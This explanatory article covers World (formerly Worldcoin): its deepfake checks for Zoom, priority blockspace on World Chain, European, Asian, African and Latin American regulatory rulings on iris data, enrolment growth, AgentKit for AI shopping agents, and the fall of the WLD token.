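World's advertising for the product cites a fraud at the engineering firm Arup. In 2024 an employee there transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Suppose a company with the same worry requires World ID for Zoom, and its finance chief joins a call. The system compares three images:

1. a signed photograph that the Orb took when the chief enrolled, which is stored on the chief's phone
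2. a live selfie, taken in the app
3. frames from the Zoom video

A match between the selfie and the Orb's photograph shows that the person with the phone is the person who enrolled, and a match with the video shows that the same person's face is on the call. A "Human" badge then appears on the participant's picture, visible to everyone on the call. The comparison runs on the participant's device, and World says no personal data leaves the phone, according to The Next Web (2026).

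An impostor who uses a generated copy of the finance chief's face can't get a badge with his own World ID, because the video won't match his selfie. He could get one by showing his own face, but then the employee would see a stranger. The badge therefore protects people who know what the finance chief looks like, but it is less useful on a first call with a new supplier.

The Next Web contrasts this approach with the deepfake detectors already sold for Zoom. Those detectors look for flaws in the picture, which become harder to find as generators improve. Deep Face compares the picture with a known face, so even a flawless fake of the wrong person fails. Its weak point is the time between checks. Torpey found that one check keeps the badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default and that employers can extend this to 30 days. Someone who took over the account an hour after the check could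 appear with the real owner's badge.

The first customers are weak evidence of demand. World named Bain Capital, Pantera Capital, VanEck Funds and two other firms as design partners. Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm had both bought WLD, so they had a financial interest in the project's success. World did not name any bank as a customer when it launched its banking products.

### Ten places in a block

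World Chain is a layer-2 blockchain, which means it processes transactions on its own computers and records the results on a larger chain, Ethereum, so that Ethereum doesn't have to process each one. World built it with software from Optimism, whose main chain the project had used until then. The project had outgrown that chain, where in April 2024 its users accounted for almost half of the activity and sometimes more than 80%, according to Fortune (2024).

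Blockchain users normally pay a fee, called gas, for each transaction. World Chain gives verified humans an allowance of free gas, so they can claim a token grant or send a small payment without paying a fee. They can pay other fees in WLD or in ether, Ethereum's currency.

Free gas doesn't help when blocks are full, because each block fits a limited number of transactions and the highest bidders usually go first. World therefore reserves part of each block for people with an Orb-verified World ID, a feature it calls Priority Blockspace for Humans.

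If a block has room for ten transactions and trading bots submit 40, offering $1 for each, the bots fill the whole block in an ordinary auction. A user named Ana, who offers one cent to claim her WLD grant, waits for as long as they keep bidding.

Now suppose the chain reserves three of the ten places for verified humans. Ana's phone attaches a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a World ID. The software that assembles the block checks the proof and puts her transaction at the top at no extra charge, while the bots compete for the other seven places. According to CryptoPotato, the reservation switches on automatically when the network is congested.

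The bots' owner may have a World ID too. Worldcoin's *World Chain*, the project's code repository, describes a monthly quota for each World ID to stop him from filling the reserved places. If the quota were five, an owner with one World ID and a thousand bots would get five priority transactions a month. The proofs enforce the quota without revealing who he is, just as a nullifier stops someone from voting twice. He could still rent other people's World IDs, but each would give him only five more transactions a month.

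Ana could not have used the reserved places in October 2024. FullyCrypto's *World Chain Mainnet Goes Live* listed free gas and priority blockspace as features of the new chain, but the priority system was still on a test network in March 2025. Flashbots, which makes software for ordering transactions, was promoting it there with Tools for Humanity. U.Today's *World Hits 13 Million Verified Users With PBH Protocol Mainnet Release* (2025) reported that the system reached the main network in June 2025, eight months after the launch.

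## Reception and later course, October 2024 to October 2026

### The first days

Reporters disagreed about whether anyone needed the product. In The Verge article *Sam Altman's eyeball-scanning crypto project has a new Orb*, Roth wrote that World had designed the Orb to solve "a problem that does not currently exist". Axios wrote that proving you are human was becoming a real issue, though arguably one that people would not have without AI. It also reported that World's use of biometrics still put many people off.

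Roth's verdict was too strong, because fraudsters had already taken $25.6 million from Arup with a faked video call. But World had no agreement with Zoom, Apple or Meta in 2024, so it had not yet shown that the companies whose users faced the problem wanted its solution.

Reports of the token's price seem to conflict. Nelson reported that WLD fell about 5% "after the presentation", without giving times. Hoang (2024), in *Worldcoin Rebrands as "World" and Launches World Chain*, reported a 3.9% rise "following the event" but also a 3.61% fall over 24 hours, to $2.17. That article appeared at 04:06 UTC on 18 October, when it was still the evening of the event in San Francisco. The reports can both be right if the price dropped during or just after the keynote and then partly recovered. Either move was small compared with WLD's fall of about 80% from its March 2024 peak of $11.90.

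### Altman's two companies

At the event, someone asked Altman whether he had created the problem he was trying to solve. He replied that he did not see it as "creating a problem over here and solving it over there", and that proof of personhood would matter for reasons besides AI.

The objection grew stronger in September 2025, when OpenAI launched its video app Sora 2 and realistic AI videos of Altman quickly filled the app's feed. Torpey pointed out that Altman was now on both sides of the problem, because OpenAI made convincing fakes easy to create and World sold people a way to show that they were real.

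Altman has a fair point that convincing fakes would exist without OpenAI, since other companies build similar models. But he still has a conflict of interest, even if he acts in good faith, because he leads a company that decides how freely people can make fakes with its models and chairs another that gains customers when people stop trusting what they see. The objection applies less to Blania, who has no such role at OpenAI.

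### Who controlled the iris codes

Blania had said on stage that the project never stores a complete iris scan and splits the data so that no single organisation controls it. Two months later, on 19 December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority (BayLDA) announced the result of an investigation it had begun in April 2023. Its press release, *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024), explains that the company must comply with the outcome throughout Europe.

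In the full decision, the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text in a database from July 2023 to May 2024. The project then moved to a first version of multi-party computation, which it was still using when Blania spoke. An enrolment worked as follows:

1. The Orb sent the complete iris code to the project's servers over an encrypted connection.
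2. The German subsidiary of Tools for Humanity compared the code with its shares of the enrolled codes, then passed the complete code to Worldcoin Europe, a subsidiary of the foundation.
3. Worldcoin Europe did the same with its own shares and sent back its partial results.
4. Tools for Humanity added the two sets of results. If the person was new, each company stored one share of the code.

By October 2024 the project no longer kept complete iris codes, as it had until May. But a single organisation, the foundation, controlled the data, and both companies processed the shares on its instructions. Both also used Amazon's cloud, which the authority called a "single point of failure". The foundation replied that its contracts penalised anyone who merged the shares, and that nobody could plausibly hack both databases. The authority did not accept that the two companies were independent enough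 to keep the shares apart, because they were closely connected and both under the foundation's direction.

The authority based this part of the decision on slides and contracts because it postponed a detailed technical examination. This part does not cover AMPC, the later system with outside operators.

The two sides also disagreed about what it means to identify someone. The foundation argued that iris codes were not personal data, because it did not link them to names and only wanted to know whether someone signing up was new, not who they were. The authority answered that the system could recognise a returning person only by distinguishing them from everyone else. In European law this counts as identification, even without a name.

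Outside operators make it much harder for World to merge the shares, but they do not settle this disagreement, because AMPC is also designed to recognise an eye it has seen before. World maintains that the data is anonymous once it leaves the Orb. If so, people have no legal right to have their shares deleted. In an interview summarised in *The iris business in Latin America* (2026), published by the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, the group's Lucía Camacho said that transforming personal data into other kinds of information helps large technology companies evade regulators.

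Deletion is a hard problem for World. Suppose a forum bans Ben, who then has his iris code deleted and visits an Orb again. The system finds no match and accepts a new public key from him. His new private key produces a new nullifier, so the forum lets him back in. The foundation argued that letting people withdraw consent and erase their codes would defeat the purpose of World ID. The authority put the right to erasure first. World could make people wait before enrolling again, but it would have to keep some record of their eyes during the wait.

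The authority also found that World ID always sends the user's IP address to Worldcoin, even though the zero-knowledge proof hides the user's identity from the app.

The authority ordered the foundation to:

- delete the iris codes and shares collected through its European subsidiary up to 13 December 2024
- get explicit consent before keeping anyone's data for later comparisons
- let people have their data erased.

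Missing every order once would bring penalty payments of €440,000, and the authority reserved the right to impose fines as well. The deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, and World appealed. According to BeInCrypto, World said the findings "largely pertain to outdated operations and technologies". That was true of the plain-text database, but not of the arrangement between the two companies, which the decision describes as current.

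### Consent and payment

Elsewhere, several authorities objected to the way the project recruited people:

- In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin companies to delete the biometric data they had collected in the country. It found that they had used WLD to induce people to consent, Torpey reports.
- The same month, Indonesia temporarily suspended the project after public complaints about suspicious activities, according to heise's *Data protection violation*, which also mentions a prohibition in Brazil.
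- In October 2025, the Philippines' National Privacy Commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting and processing data. It ruled that the tokens were an "undue influence" that made consent invalid. The commission also found no proof that the Orb deletes data within seconds, according to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*. The company planned to appeal.
- Days later, Colombia ordered World to shut down immediately for violating data protection law.
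- In November 2025, Thailand ordered the company to stop scanning and delete 1.2 million people's iris data. The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* reports that the regulator objected to both the collection and the payments. The company paused scanning and planned to go to court, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*.

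Even if better cryptography made iris codes impossible to read, the Kenyan court could still object that people had agreed to the scan because they needed the money, which made their consent invalid. To resolve that objection, World would have to change what it offers them.

In January 2026, Tools for Humanity told the Spanish regulator AEPD that it would reopen in Barcelona the next month, offering local or online services and digital subscriptions instead of WLD. These are still payments, but they are harder to turn into cash. At least for this pilot, the plan also dropped one of Blania's four steps, which was to give verified people a share in the network.

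AEPD responded on 13 February with a formal warning, which neither banned the relaunch nor found a violation. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) sets out the agency's reasons. AEPD provisionally rejected the company's view that checking uniqueness does not count as identification. It also doubted the "personal custody" model, in which users keep their biometric data on their own phones, because they can access the data only through the company's app. The company postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

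The AEPD also said that the company must consider whether a method without biometrics would work equally well. The Philippine commission had made a weaker version of this point, suggesting that a person's physical presence at registration could show that they were not a bot. Physical presence can show this, but it can't show that the person has not already registered, which is why World scans irises.

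The company also told AEPD that since October 2025, the German arm of Tools for Humanity has been solely responsible for Orb data from people in Spain, and that the foundation no longer processes any. World says this is because AMPC leaves the foundation with no personal data to process. The change moved legal responsibility from the non-profit to Blania's company, although he had planned for the protocol to outgrow the company.

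### From consumers to companies and agents

World launched in the United States in April 2025 and began offering Americans its token, which it had previously withheld from them. In December 2025 it relaunched World App with encrypted chat and more ways to pay. Both launches targeted ordinary consumers, as the 2024 event had.

In 2026 Blania and his colleagues turned to companies and AI agents. Axios reported that by the "Lift Off" event that April, World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up, but companies were increasingly looking for ways to verify that a real human was behind an online interaction. World upgraded the World ID protocol, made it open source and introduced a separate World ID app. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* describes a live demonstration in which a deepfake of Blania appeared on screen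 before the real Blania joined remotely and passed a selfie check. The identity company Okta announced a feature for delegating authority to agents, and the investment firm VanEck started a pilot.

In October 2026, World made the new app available in more than 150 countries. The app handles three types of proof, but proof of human still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). That month, Blania presented products for banks that combine cryptographic credentials, verification of AI agents and checks that a live person is present, Singal reports.

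### Lending a World ID to an agent

World released AgentKit, its toolkit for AI agents, in March 2026. It works with x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed so software can pay for things online, according to NoCash's *World launches tool to verify humans behind AI shopping agents* (2026). A payment shows a shop that an agent has money, and AgentKit adds evidence that a verified human is behind the agent.

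Suppose a shop sells one hat per person, and Ana wants her agent to buy one.

1. Ana authorises the agent, which links it to her World ID.
2. The agent presents evidence of this link when it places the order.
3. The shop checks the evidence. It learns that the agent acts for a verified human and can recognise that human's other agents, but it does not learn Ana's name.
4. The shop sells the hat if no agent of Ana's has already bought one.

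If Ana sends ten agents, the shop sells a hat to one and turns away the other nine.

World tested a limit of one hat per person with 500 hats. AI agents found the shop with a search tool, applied a discount and completed the purchase. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that buyers in four countries claimed all 500 and that extra agents did not get anyone a second hat. The test shows that the limit works for willing participants and a cheap product. It is weak evidence that the limit would work for concert tickets, where a reseller could afford to rent other people's World IDs.

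A limit per person is useful because agents are easy to create. The Defiant reports that the number of agents using one blockchain standard grew from 337 to nearly 130,000 in the first months of 2026. Without something like AgentKit, a shop can't tell whether many of those agents work for the same person.

Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, wrote that a company built on protecting humans from bots was now helping bots "borrow a person's humanity". AgentKit is consistent with Blania's argument at the OpenAI Forum in 2023 that proof of personhood would cap the number of agents each person could deploy. But in 2024 the project promised to show whether a user was human, whereas AgentKit shows that some human has authorised a machine.

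World also wants AgentKit to make agents accountable. A shop could refuse further orders from a person whose agent had cheated it, but it could not find out whom to sue. The refusal might not last either, because the right to erasure that Bavaria ordered would let the person enrol again without the shop recognising them.

### From seven million to eighteen million

World reported nearly 18 million verified people in March 2026, in more than 160 countries. The earlier totals show how the pace of enrolment changed:

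| Date | People verified | Average monthly increase since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2.3 million | |
| October 2024 | about 7 million | 390,000 |
| June 2025 | 13 million | 750,000 |
| March 2026 | nearly 18 million | 560,000 |

Enrolment sped up after the rename and then slowed, probably in part because of the orders in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The 1.2 million people scanned in Thailand equal about one in 15 of the March 2026 total.

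At 560,000 new people a month, World would need nearly 150 years to reach a billion. If it kept growing by 38% every nine months, as it did between the last two totals, it would need a little over nine years. In October 2024, when World had less than half as many members, the same kind of calculation gave about four and a half years.

The app had 15 million users in October 2024 and more than 20 million that December, including people who had never visited an Orb, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*.

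### The coin after the rename

The project still depended on its coin for money. It sold $135 million of WLD in May 2025 and another $52.5 million in July 2026. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reports that the second sale was meant to fund bringing World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents. Bain Capital's crypto arm bought tokens in both sales, and Pantera led the second. Bain Capital and Pantera were also design partners for World ID for Zoom, so investors in the coin were among the first customers of the identity business.

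Torpey had argued in 2021 that giving away a coin nobody wanted was "a game of hot potato", because people would sell it immediately. By October 2026, WLD was about 95% below its peak, which implies a price of around $0.60, roughly a quarter of its price on the night of the rename. The fall fits Torpey's argument, though it could have other causes. It also makes the project harder to run, because each token now raises less money from investors and gives people less reason to visit an Orb. Tools for Humanity told staff about layoffs in June 2026.

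World's executives talked less about the coin. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "90% of the crypto space is BS, but 10% is profound". The Barcelona pilot would have tested whether people would visit an Orb without the coin, but the company postponed it after the AEPD's warning.
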